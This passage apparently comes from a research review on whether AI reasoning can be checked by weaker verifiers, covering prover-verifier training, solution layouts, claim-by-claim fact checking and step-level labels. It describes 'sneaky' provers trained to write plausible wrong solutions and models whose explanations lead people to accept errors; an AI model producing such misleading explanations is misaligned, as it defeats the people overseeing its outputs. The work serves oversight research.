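Kim and Lee used much smaller models than OpenAI had: Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translators, and Qwen2 with 1.5 billion for the verifier. These were the results on 1,024 grade-school maths problems:

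| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original method | 22.3% |

The translator avoided the loss of accuracy almost by design, because its instructions included the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found its explanations easier to check. They report only that the explanations generally became shorter and more structured.

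The 22.3% figure probably overstates the performance loss from the original method. Kim and Lee used different models and a different learning algorithm, gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, and stopped after the sneaky prover failed to catch up with the helpful one in the fourth round. Their version achieved about a quarter of the improvement from correctness-only training, compared with half in OpenAI's version. Kim and Lee also suggest that the prover might have done better if it could have worked through the problem before writing its explanation.

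One example shows how rewriting can make a solution harder to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126, added 42 and answered 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator stated yesterday's number, calculated today's 126 and then answered 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote essentially the same two steps but answered 126.

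A checker who judged only the steps would accept both solutions. The wrong one may look better, because its answer matches its last calculation. The checker has to notice that the question asks for a total and that neither solution adds anything up to tell them apart. Kim and Lee describe the faithful version as getting "straight to the point". This is a single example, but an explanation may be shorter because it lacks a step that the checker needs, no matter who rewrites it.

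### Later tests used models, not people

No later study appears to have repeated OpenAI's test with people, though other researchers have since examined related questions with AI models as the readers. In September 2026, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* still cited only Kirchner and colleagues for the finding that training models to be checkable helps people who are short of time.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle and maths task. They removed the stated answer from each model's reasoning and asked GPT-4o-mini to work it out from what remained, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counted as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer. Training a 3-billion-parameter model only for correct answers lowered its sufficiency score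 on 17 of the 40 tasks. One such model improved at rearranging grids of numbers while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

Adding a reward for sufficient reasoning raised the score and left accuracy about the same. The improvement remained when Yu and colleagues removed passages that only repeated the question. This suggests that a legibility tax is not inevitable. However, their measure is more lenient than OpenAI's because it tests whether a strong model can recover an answer, not whether a weak one can spot a mistake, and reasoning can pass even when necessary steps are missing.

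*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) used weak models as the readers, giving them increasingly long portions of the reasoning from 12 open models and having them try to finish each problem. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, but the correlation was modest (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked eleventh for helpfulness. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first with 70% accuracy, so a fairly accurate model can still write reasoning that weaker models can use.

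Roytburg and colleagues then asked weak models to judge whether complete solutions were correct. On competition mathematics with naturally occurring errors, the checkers reached an F1 of 0.80 on Kimi's solutions and 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's. Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B made their errors on different mixes of problems, but the helpfulness ranking also predicted the checkers' success when a larger model had inserted the errors.

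Longer reasoning tended to help the weak models more, but extra length can be a burden for a person with 45 seconds. On graduate-level science questions, the link between helpful reasoning and successful checking disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues accounted for length. They attribute this to the weak models' lack of scientific knowledge.

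## Do people find more errors when a solution is laid out in steps?

OpenAI's 45-second test did not isolate the effect of steps. Other experiments varied the layout more directly, with mixed results. Redesigned layouts helped students find the faulty step in maths solutions, but with coloured highlights, readers worked faster and were worse at catching wrong answers. None of these experiments compared steps with ordinary prose while keeping everything else the same.

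### Plain text against interactive layouts

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 students at two US universities ten solutions each to grade-school maths problems. Each student saw one of four layouts:

- Plain text: the problem, a written explanation that goes step by step, and the answer.
- One step at a time: the same explanation cut into blocks, with buttons to move forwards and back.
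- Code-like: each step as a line that defines or updates a quantity.
- Graph: quantities as boxes, joined by lines that stand for the operations between them.

All the layouts except plain text also placed the problem beside the explanation, summarised its key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour. The students had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, name the faulty step.

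| Layout | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

People did significantly better with every interactive layout than with plain text, both in their verdicts and in locating the error. The interactive layouts did not differ significantly from one another in verdicts, and no two layouts differed significantly in speed.

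The share of correct verdicts is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average for any layout. A layout that only made students more suspicious would therefore have raised their scores. Each student judged just one correct solution, so there are only about 31 verdicts per layout for estimating false alarms.

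The results for locating errors are better evidence because the solutions had four to seven steps, so a student who suspected an error but hadn't seen it would usually name the wrong step. Students named the right step 19 percentage points more often with the graph than with plain text.

It is less clear which feature of the layouts helped. The plain version already explained the solution step by step, so the experiment did not compare steps with prose. Showing one step at a time cannot fully explain the benefit, because readers did about as well with the code-like layout, which did not do this.

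The colours and the summary may have saved students from searching the question for each number. For example, one problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long. To check a step that multiplies by ten, a reader has to confirm that ten is the number of tiles along the width, which is easier if the number has the same colour in the question and the step, and the question stays in view. But Zhou and colleagues did not test the features separately.

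Zhou and colleagues looked at nine types of error separately, including wrong calculations, wrong units and missing steps. The layouts did not differ significantly for any of them, which they take to mean that the benefit extends across error types. But there were only about 31 verdicts per layout on each type, too few to detect a difference of ten points reliably. If the layouts helped a great deal with wrong numbers and not at all with missing steps, this test would probably not show it.

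The paper reports the same overall result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for verdicts, locating errors and time. Three different sets of measurements are very unlikely to produce exactly the same value, so at least two of these results are probably mistakes. The claims about accuracy are based on comparisons between pairs of layouts, which have their own values.

Finally, these students were not weak checkers in the sense of lacking knowledge. All had taken a maths course beyond high school, and the problems were meant for children. They also had unlimited time.

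### Faster with highlights, but more errors missed

Colour highlighting can also do harm. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested highlighted chain of thought, in which a model marks the key facts in a question and the places where its answer uses them. The reader sees each fact and its uses in the same colour.

The test used 60 correct and 60 wrong answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Nguyen and colleagues made a plain version of each answer by removing the highlights, so the wording stayed the same. They then had 63 students judge ten answers each, either all highlighted or all plain, with at most two minutes per answer and no scratch paper. The published accuracies give these rates:

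| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| False alarm rate | 21.2% | 15.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75.5% | 69.7% |
| Average time | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |

Students with highlights were about 15 seconds faster and rejected fewer correct answers, but they also caught fewer of the wrong ones, only slightly more than half. The drop in wrong answers caught is the more reliable result. If the two groups were about equal in size and the published spreads are standard deviations between students, that drop is about 2.6 standard errors. The drop in correct answers rejected is only about 0.9 standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

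The scoring may explain part of both differences. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded the student's verdict as "incorrect". The students with plain text were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. Each time-out counted as a caught error if the answer was wrong and as a false alarm if it was right.

Some of the errors that students missed suggest why highlights can mislead. One question asked how many field goals a kicker made in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage mentioned three, but the model highlighted only two and answered "two". A reader who followed the highlights would find those two in the passage and could easily overlook the third. In another case, the model highlighted the right numbers but calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. The highlights correctly showed where the numbers came from but couldn't help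 a reader check the multiplication.

Nguyen and colleagues still estimate that highlights would improve people's overall accuracy by about three points in practice, because models are right most of the time. If 10 of 100 answers were wrong, then by the rates in the table, readers of plain text would judge about 78 answers correctly and readers of highlighted text about 82, while someone who accepted every answer without reading it would be right 90 times. But readers of highlighted text would miss 4.5 of the 10 wrong answers, compared with 2.8 for readers of plain text.

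The interactive maths layouts also used colour, yet students found more errors with them. Those students had no time limit, and they saw so many wrong solutions that they may have become wary. The layouts' other features may have outweighed any harm from the colours. Nguyen and colleagues changed only the highlights, so their experiment is a cleaner test of colour, but it doesn't test whether steps help because both versions had the same steps.

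### Can there be too much structure?

If steps help, one might expect a plan or a list of subproblems to help even more. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested this with 50 participants and six formats. GPT-5 answered the same problems in each format:

- a direct answer
- an ordinary chain of steps
- a chain chosen by a vote among several attempts, shown with the level of agreement
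- a plan followed by its execution
- a series of subproblems
- a general template applied to the problem

The problems covered arithmetic, logic and questions that combine facts from several documents. Lim and colleagues kept only 27 problems, all ones that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format. To test error detection, they inserted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, into the solutions to nine of these problems.

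Participants preferred the plans and subproblems, but they detected and located errors better in ordinary chains of steps. The preferred formats led to more false alarms on correct solutions, and people tended to trust them highly and were less willing to check them.

A plan gives the reader more to check, since each part of it has to be sound and the later steps have to follow it. The reader therefore has more chances to raise a false alarm, which could explain the result. Differences in content could also explain it, because GPT-5 wrote each version separately and the versions differed in more than their layout. Lim and colleagues also inserted errors into the multi-document answers only in the subproblem and template formats, so an average over all the problems compares different sets of errors.

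These results do not necessarily conflict with those for the interactive maths layouts, where plain text came last. Lim and colleagues' website showed the ordinary chain as separate steps, so it may have been closer to the one-step-at-a-time layout than to a block of text. Their experiment is mainly evidence against adding more structure to a chain that already has steps.

Seeing a model's reasoning may not help checkers who can work out the answer without it. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition maths problems, and half of the answers were wrong. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. Each condition had 152 verdicts, so the difference is about four verdicts and could be due to chance.

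AI models that had to judge the same answers without thinking first improved much more when shown the reasoning, from 55.0% to 84.8%. Models that could think first improved only from 85.0% to 90.8%. This suggests that written reasoning is more useful to a checker who cannot solve the problem. But Zhu and colleagues chose the 40 answers so that an AI judge misjudged half of them from the answer alone, which probably exaggerates the improvement from 55.0%.

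Rewording the reasoning did not help AI judges catch errors unless the new version added information, such as inconsistencies found by comparing several solutions. If people respond the same way, a new layout will do little for a checker who already reads the whole solution carefully. It could still help someone who would otherwise lose track or skip a step.

### Dividing programs and data analyses

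Researchers can divide a computer program differently and check that it still does the same thing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, did this to study how people repair faulty programs. GPT-4 rewrote each program as a set of smaller functions, each with its own subtask. The researchers accepted the new version only if it gave the same outputs as the original on a set of tests, and kept the original if repeated attempts failed.

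The participants were 11 expert programmers and 19 less experienced ones, who worked for 177 hours in total. Splitting helped both groups repair more of the 30 programs completely:

| Participants | Original program | Divided program |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |

With divided programs, the non-experts did slightly better than unaided experts. They also took 12 minutes instead of 40 to get the programs to pass 68% of the test cases. Almost all of the benefit came on hard problems. On programs that non-experts could repair in less than 25 minutes, splitting made little difference.

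Wen and colleagues also tried a mechanical rule that turned every loop and "if" statement into its own function. This produced the most functions and the simplest ones, but did not help people much. The successful method used examples of splits that had helped or hindered earlier participants. In one case, it created a function that handled a single door, inside another that handled all the doors. This showed that the program treated each door separately, although the doors in the problem affected one another.

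These are the largest gains in any experiment described here, but they are in repairing programs, not in deciding whether a program is right. Every program was faulty and participants knew they had to fix it, so there could be no false alarms. They could also run the code to see whether it passed, which someone checking a medical answer cannot do. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test subtle errors that people tend to overlook. The time limit is also unclear, because the instructions allowed people to stop after 30 minutes but the paper reports unaided repair times of at least 68 minutes for experts and 74 for non-experts.

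The same splits helped GPT-4 judge whether its own programs were correct, raising its accuracy from 10.2% to 42.9% on one set of problems. But most of the programs were wrong, so GPT-4's accuracy would also have risen if it had just rejected more of them.

A smaller experiment on data analysis found no clear improvement. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, had 18 experienced analysts use three AI tools for two tasks each. A chat tool solved the whole task at once. A stepwise tool solved it one subgoal at a time, showing its assumptions and code for each. A phased tool presented all the assumptions first, then a plan, then the code. Users could edit the assumptions only in the stepwise and phased tools.

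Each task contained two traps that the AI had failed to avoid in every trial run. For example, when asked for the top-rated Nivea products, it overlooked the company's sub-brands and misread the column of ratings. The analysts knew they were responsible for finding such mistakes. They had 15 minutes per task and had to say when they thought the result was correct.

Analysts used each tool for 36 tasks. They declared a task finished while a mistake remained 13 times with the chat tool, 10 times with the phased tool and 8 times with the stepwise tool, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.606). They failed to complete four tasks with the stepwise tool and one with the chat tool, although these numbers are too small to mean much. Average times did not differ significantly either, and thinking aloud may have slowed people down.

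The analysts did feel significantly more in control with the stepwise and phased tools, and found it easier to intervene when the AI went wrong. One said that with the chat tool's fixed assumptions they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". But people can feel more in control without catching more errors, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues say that future work should measure actual control. As in the programming experiment, the AI's first result was always wrong, so the experiment could not measure false alarms.

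### Proofs written in levels

Mathematics teachers proposed new layouts for proofs long before language models existed. In 1983 the mathematician Uri Leron suggested writing a proof in levels, with a summary of the main ideas at the top and the details in the levels below. He argued that readers could then follow the main argument without getting lost.

Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, compared this format with ordinary proofs. In an online test, 300 students from leading US mathematics departments each read one of two proofs, then answered questions without looking back at it. One proof used familiar methods from calculus to show that a certain equation has no solution except zero. The other used less familiar methods to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

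Of the students who read the structured calculus proof, 76% recognised a good summary of it, compared with 63% of those who read the ordinary version. But only 63% of those who read the structured proof about primes successfully applied its argument to an example, compared with 91% for the ordinary version. The other seven comparisons showed no significant difference, and both groups rated their own understanding about equally.

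Interviews with another 18 students suggest a reason. Fourteen complained that the structured proofs jumped around. The ordinary proof about primes first shows that a product of numbers with remainder 1 also has remainder 1, then uses this fact a few lines later. The structured version first announces a number with two special properties, explains how one might think of such a number, defines it, and only then proves the properties, with the fact about products coming last. A reader checking the argument has to remember claims from one level while looking for their support in another.

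Familiarity with the subject also seemed to matter. Some students liked a summary first, but others could make sense of it only after reading the details. Fuller and colleagues suggest that a summary helps readers who already know the method and may confuse others. If so, a summary could be least useful to a weak checker.

The study is only indirectly relevant to error detection, because all the proofs were correct and the questions tested understanding, not whether students could spot a flaw. The ordinary version was also a list of short numbered steps, so the study compared a list in logical order with a hierarchy. For someone who wants to check each inference, the results favour keeping a claim close to its support. Fuller and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a computer highlighted the logical connections in a proof. Students who read this version did no better in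 later tests than those who had read the proof as ordinary text.

### The missing comparison

Programmers repaired divided programs much faster. Students also judged highlighted answers faster, but they missed more errors, so the time saved is a benefit only if people still find as many errors. The best evidence for better detection is that students located more faulty steps in the interactive maths layouts, but those layouts changed several things at once, so the division into steps may not explain the improvement. There is even less evidence on false alarms, because most of the experiments used few or no correct solutions.

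A direct test would show people the same words in two layouts. One version could give the calculation for drug D as a paragraph: "On placebo, 86 of 200 patients relapsed. On drug D, 60 of 200 did. That is 26 fewer, a reduction of 30%." The other would put each sentence on its own numbered line, without colours, summaries or buttons. Half of the solutions would be wrong, everyone would have the same amount of time for each solution, and the researchers would report detection and false alarms separately. The test would also need checkers who could not solve the problems themselves, since most participants so far could probably have solved them with enough time.

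The test would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in detection from 70% to 80%, researchers would need about 290 verdicts on wrong solutions for each layout, even if all the verdicts were independent. To have the same chance of noticing a fall in false alarms from 20% to 15%, they would need about 900 verdicts on correct solutions for each layout, compared with the roughly 31 that Zhou and colleagues had. A test of this size is feasible, since the contractors in OpenAI's 45-second test made almost 16,000 judgments.

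## Do people judge facts better one claim at a time?

People who rate factual text one unit at a time agree more on scores than people who rate it as a whole, but no experiment described here shows that they also catch more errors. The evidence is clearer that showing quotations from sources beside a claim can help, while showing an AI verdict leads many people to repeat the AI's mistakes.

### Rating long summaries unit by unit

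*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of rating the same 120 summaries, each about 200 words long. Some summarized science fiction stories from the SQuALITY dataset, and the others summarized biomedical articles from PubMed. A summary is faithful if the source states or clearly implies everything in it. In one condition, raters gave each summary a single faithfulness score. In the other, they judged each unit, usually a clause, as faithful or not, and the score was the share of faithful units. Three people rated everything. The table shows the average standard deviation between their scores on a 100-point scale.

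| Summaries | Whole summary | Unit by unit |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Some of this improvement comes from how the scores are calculated. Suppose two people each reject three different units of a 20-unit summary. Both give it 85%, so their scores agree perfectly even though they disagree about six units. The scales also differed. On the five-point scale used for whole PubMed summaries, raters who disagree at all are at least 20 points apart out of 100. The largest improvement, on SQuALITY, is also the least certain, because the whole-summary scores came from an earlier study with different raters.

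Judging every clause is slow, so Krishna and colleagues drew random halves of the unit ratings to see how much would be lost by rating only a sample. The halves ranked the summaries much as the full ratings did (Kendall's tau was 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order), but the spread between raters grew by 30% to 40%. On PubMed summaries, when 30% of the units or fewer were used, raters differed more than when scoring whole summaries.

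Checking a sample of claims is good enough for comparing AI models that make many errors. It is a poor way to confirm that a single answer is correct, because the sample may miss the only false claim.

### Agreement without accuracy

Raters can agree on every unit and still all misjudge the answer. Once someone has corrected the 30%, for example, three people could all approve the four claims about drug D and still miss the false link and the liver damage. Krishna and colleagues' definition of faithfulness also covers only what a summary states. To catch omissions in clinical summaries, *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* proposes having clinicians list the key facts a summary must contain, then having AI models check for them.

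Agreement can also be high just because most of the items being judged are correct. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, four physicians reviewed an AI checker's verdicts on single medical facts and were unanimous on 85% of them. Their Fleiss' kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.16. The paper attributes the low kappa to the checker's accuracy. When nearly every verdict is right, reviewers who approve almost everything will usually agree by chance, so kappa subtracts most of their agreement. Neither figure measures how well the physicians could spot a wrong verdict.

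Checking one fact at a time does not guarantee agreement either. Experts who checked single facts in AI summaries of cancer research had agreement scores of only 0.36 to 0.43, according to *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*.

### Clinicians judging claims and sentences

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) compared checking individual claims with checking sentences. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. An AI model wrote some of the summaries and clinicians wrote the others. Three clinicians marked each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the patient's notes.

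They agreed more often on atomic claims than on sentences. For the AI's summaries, agreement was 88.5% on claims and 84.7% on sentences. For the human summaries, it was 73.3% on claims and 66.6% on sentences.

Some of this increase would come just from using smaller units, because each one contains less to disagree about. The summaries contained about 2.2 claims per sentence. If two clinicians agreed on 88.5% of claims and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on every claim in a sentence only about 76% of the time, below the 84.7% agreement observed for sentences. So splitting may not have made clinicians agree more about a summary as a whole.

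Rewriting also contributed. About 20% of the sentences in the human summaries were fragments, plans, questions or other statements that nobody could properly call true or false, compared with 0.4% of the claims that a model extracted from the same text. But the model also introduced mistakes. One sentence listed several tests and findings, and the model extracted from it the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye, which such a scan cannot show.

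Most of the disagreement concerned possible errors. When at least one clinician chose "not supported", agreement was only 31% to 34% for both claims and sentences, so there is little sign that splitting helped clinicians agree on what was wrong. The figure is low partly because a single such vote puts a statement in this group. Even so, if the figure is an average over pairs of clinicians, the published counts imply that all three chose "not supported" for fewer than one in ten of these statements.

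Chung and colleagues used the clinicians' majority vote as the correct answer, with further review where all three differed, so the study cannot show whether people judged claims more accurately than sentences. VeriFact, an automatic checker, matched the correct answers for the AI's summaries more often on sentences (92.7%) than on claims (88.8%). This may be because it received whole sentences from the notes as evidence when it judged sentences, and these contain more information than the same number of claims.

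### Quotations or a verdict?

The same AI system often splits an answer, finds the evidence and tells the user what to conclude. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested which of these outputs help. People judged single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model and could search the web. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate.

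Jain and colleagues showed different groups of people different parts of an AI assistant's fact-checking output. The assistant had split each sentence into claims, searched for evidence, selected quotations, explained its reasoning about each claim, and given verdicts on the claims and the sentence. The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which the assistant's verdict often changed between attempts. The assistant was right about only 60.5% of these, so people had a chance to improve on its verdicts.

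Individuals judged 67.3% of the 280 sentences correctly without help and 73.3% with search results and selected quotations. None of the other eight forms of help produced a statistically significant improvement.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a similar pattern with single claims. They recruited 80 people online to judge claims that others had written to be deceptive, such as one about Neptune's moons and the spacecraft that have visited the planet. Some participants saw ten passages from Wikipedia. Others saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same passages, including its verdict. The table shows how often people in each study were right when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

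| Study | What people saw | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| | Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| | The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |
| Si and colleagues | No help | 61% | 49% |
| | Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| | AI explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| | Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
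| | AI arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

(The 45% is an estimate from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.)

The AI's verdict helped people when it was right and misled them when it was wrong. People over-relied on the AI, trusting it even where they would have done better alone. When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, they did worse than chance. Adding the passages did not solve the problem, although people probably read them, since they spent 2.7 minutes on each claim instead of 1.0. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' experiment. Showing arguments for both sides did reduce it in Si and colleagues' experiment, but people then gained less from correct explanations.

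The display that helped people most in Jain and colleagues' experiment did not show the assistant's list of claims, which appeared only in the assistant's reasoning. Splitting may have helped the assistant find good quotations, but the experiment gives no evidence that seeing the separate claims helped people.

### Overall accuracy can hide missed errors

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people each check 15 short answers that an AI model had extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third had an AI explanation. The published averages imply these detection and false alarm rates:

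| What people saw | Overall accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 74% | 9% | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | 81% | 16% | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | 40% | 2% | 25.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people with AI explanations missed most of the wrong answers. Their overall accuracy was still close to that of the others because they accepted almost every correct answer, and most answers were correct.

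The design may have exaggerated the harm. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check the answers, but the model that had produced the answers also wrote the explanations, and it was instructed to justify each answer, right or wrong. Still, something similar can happen whenever a model defends its own answer.

Splitting an answer into small claims helps people who can check each claim against evidence and reach their own verdict. If the AI that wrote the answer also judges the claims, people have little to add and are likely to accept its errors.

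Some pieces may be easy enough to check that a bad verdict won't mislead people. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the type of help made little difference to accuracy on simple answers, such as where a study took place. People with AI explanations did worse than those with the full article mainly on lists and summaries. But Si and colleagues' claims were also short, and people still relied too much on the explanations, so splitting an answer into short pieces offers little protection if the pieces are hard to verify.

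### When the verdict is usually right

An AI verdict can still raise people's average accuracy if it is right often enough. Compared with passages alone, Si and colleagues' explanations raised accuracy by 8 percentage points when they were right and lowered it by 19 when they were wrong. At those rates, explanations raise average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. The break-even point is about 74% when Jain and colleagues' quotations alone are compared with the same quotations plus the assistant's reasoning and verdicts. It could be different for easier claims.

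Jain and colleagues' assistant was right about 87.7% of their full set of 1,918 sentences, so accepting every verdict would beat the 75.1% that individuals achieved without help. A person checking the AI can improve on its accuracy only by catching its mistakes, and seeing its verdict makes them less likely to do so.

Jain and colleagues therefore let the assistant judge the sentences it was confident about and had people judge only the other 280. With a majority vote among people who saw quotations, this method got 91.3% of all the sentences right, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. These figures may be slightly too high because Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences.

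In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences reached 74.1%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the assistant's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

### Pointing people to the evidence

Showing raters the relevant passage may help them less than expected. Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 units of SQuALITY summaries, mixed them with 50 unaltered ones, and highlighted matching sentences in the stories. Raters were right 92% of the time with highlights and 93% without. Even highlights the researchers chose by hand made no difference to accuracy. They saved time on the first five units of a summary, but raters soon learned the story and needed them less.

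Highlights work best for correct claims, because they can lead people straight to the supporting sentence. To show that a claim is unsupported, someone has to search the rest of the source, and most of Krishna and colleagues' raters said they needed to read the whole document. A selection of passages can also make people too strict. Irons and colleagues' participants rejected more correct answers when given three paragraphs than when given the full article, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes lacked the necessary information.

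Seeing which claims lack support may make people more sceptical without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 26 researchers at NASA, who edited AI-written drafts about Mars missions while asking a chatbot about four papers. One interface split the chatbot's answers into claims, matched them to evidence in the papers, and marked unsupported claims and omissions. The other only linked the answers to source passages.

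With the claims, the researchers' trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. But they kept about as much of the drafts: similarity to the original text was 0.75, compared with 0.73 with ordinary source links. They also found the interface harder to use, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning it may have taken time away from editing. The similarity measure counted changed words, not corrected errors, so it can't show whether researchers overlooked mistakes or found nothing to correct.

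## What do solutions with every step labelled add?

Several research groups have paid people to judge AI-written solutions step by step. Researchers use these process labels to train automatic checkers and to test whether a checker can find exactly where a solution goes wrong. The labels have helped to train better checkers, but they give much less support to the idea that splitting a solution into steps lets a weak checker find errors it would otherwise miss.

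### One solution, four sets of labels

Suppose a group buys four adult tickets at £12 and three child tickets at £5, and has a voucher for £10 off. An AI model works out the price:

1. Four adult tickets cost 4 × 12 = £46.
2. Three child tickets cost 3 × 5 = £15.
3. Together they cost 46 + 15 = £61.
4. With the voucher, the group pays 61 − 10 = £53.

Step 1 is wrong, because 4 × 12 is 48. The labels for the other steps depend on the convention:

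| Convention | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | wrong | no label | no label | no label |
| Everything from the first error on is wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| A step is wrong if it rests on a wrong step | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| Judge each step on its own merits | wrong | right | right | wrong |

*Let's Verify Step by Step* mostly used the first convention and *Hard2Verify* the third. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used the second, so each of its labels describes the whole solution up to that step. The annotation tool Potato offers the second and the fourth, according to its manual, *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*.

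Each choice has a drawback. The second convention marks step 2 wrong, although it is true and uses nothing from step 1. The fourth marks step 3 correct even though its total is wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by asking only for the first error, because the correctness of later steps can be "ambiguous or debatable".

Stopping at the first mistake saves work but leaves much of a solution unlabelled. In a sample record from PRM800K, the dataset behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a model looks for the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The third of its 16 steps factorises 200,000 wrongly, and the labeller stopped there. Ten of the remaining steps correctly factorise 20! and don't depend on the mistake. The labelling took about four and a half minutes, according to OpenAI, which published the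 record.

PRM800K also has a neutral label. The first two steps in the sample record received it because they only set out a plan, which is not wrong but makes no progress. Labellers could also use it for subtly misleading steps. Researchers have to decide how to count neutral steps. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) leaves them out when it scores checkers on VisualProcessBench, a benchmark of step-by-step solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, it made little difference whether neutral steps were counted as right or wrong.

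Labellers for PRM800K had instructions to reject a step if they needed pencil and paper to check it, on the grounds that the model had not explained it well enough. A step could therefore be labelled wrong without being false, and a checker trained on these labels learns partly which steps are correct and partly which are easy to follow.

### Where one step ends

The labels also depend on where someone divides the text into steps. If the model had written steps 1 and 2 of the ticket problem on one line, that line would be wrong, and its label would not show that the children's price is right. With each step judged on its own merits, the merger would raise the share of wrong steps from two of four to two of three.

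AI models divide their solutions inconsistently. Zheng and colleagues found that some put a paragraph break after every fragment, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph. The researchers removed all the breaks and had another model insert new ones. That model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the researchers discarded any solution whose final answer had changed. OpenAI instead trained the model that wrote its solutions to put each step on its own line. The *Hard2Verify* team asked models to mark their steps and dropped solutions that consisted of a few long, dense steps.

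Even a blank step can affect a verdict. Uesato and colleagues print a solution that they considered correct but an annotator rejected because of a blank step before the final answer.

### What the first experiments compared

In 2022 Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, compared training on final answers with training on reasoning, using grade-school maths problems. They measured wrong final answers and, separately, the share of right-answer solutions that contained a wrong step. The model made 96 attempts at each problem and chose one either by majority vote or with the help of a trained checker:

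| How the model learned | How it chose an attempt | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right answers | Checker trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Checker trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
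| Imitating human solutions | Checker trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

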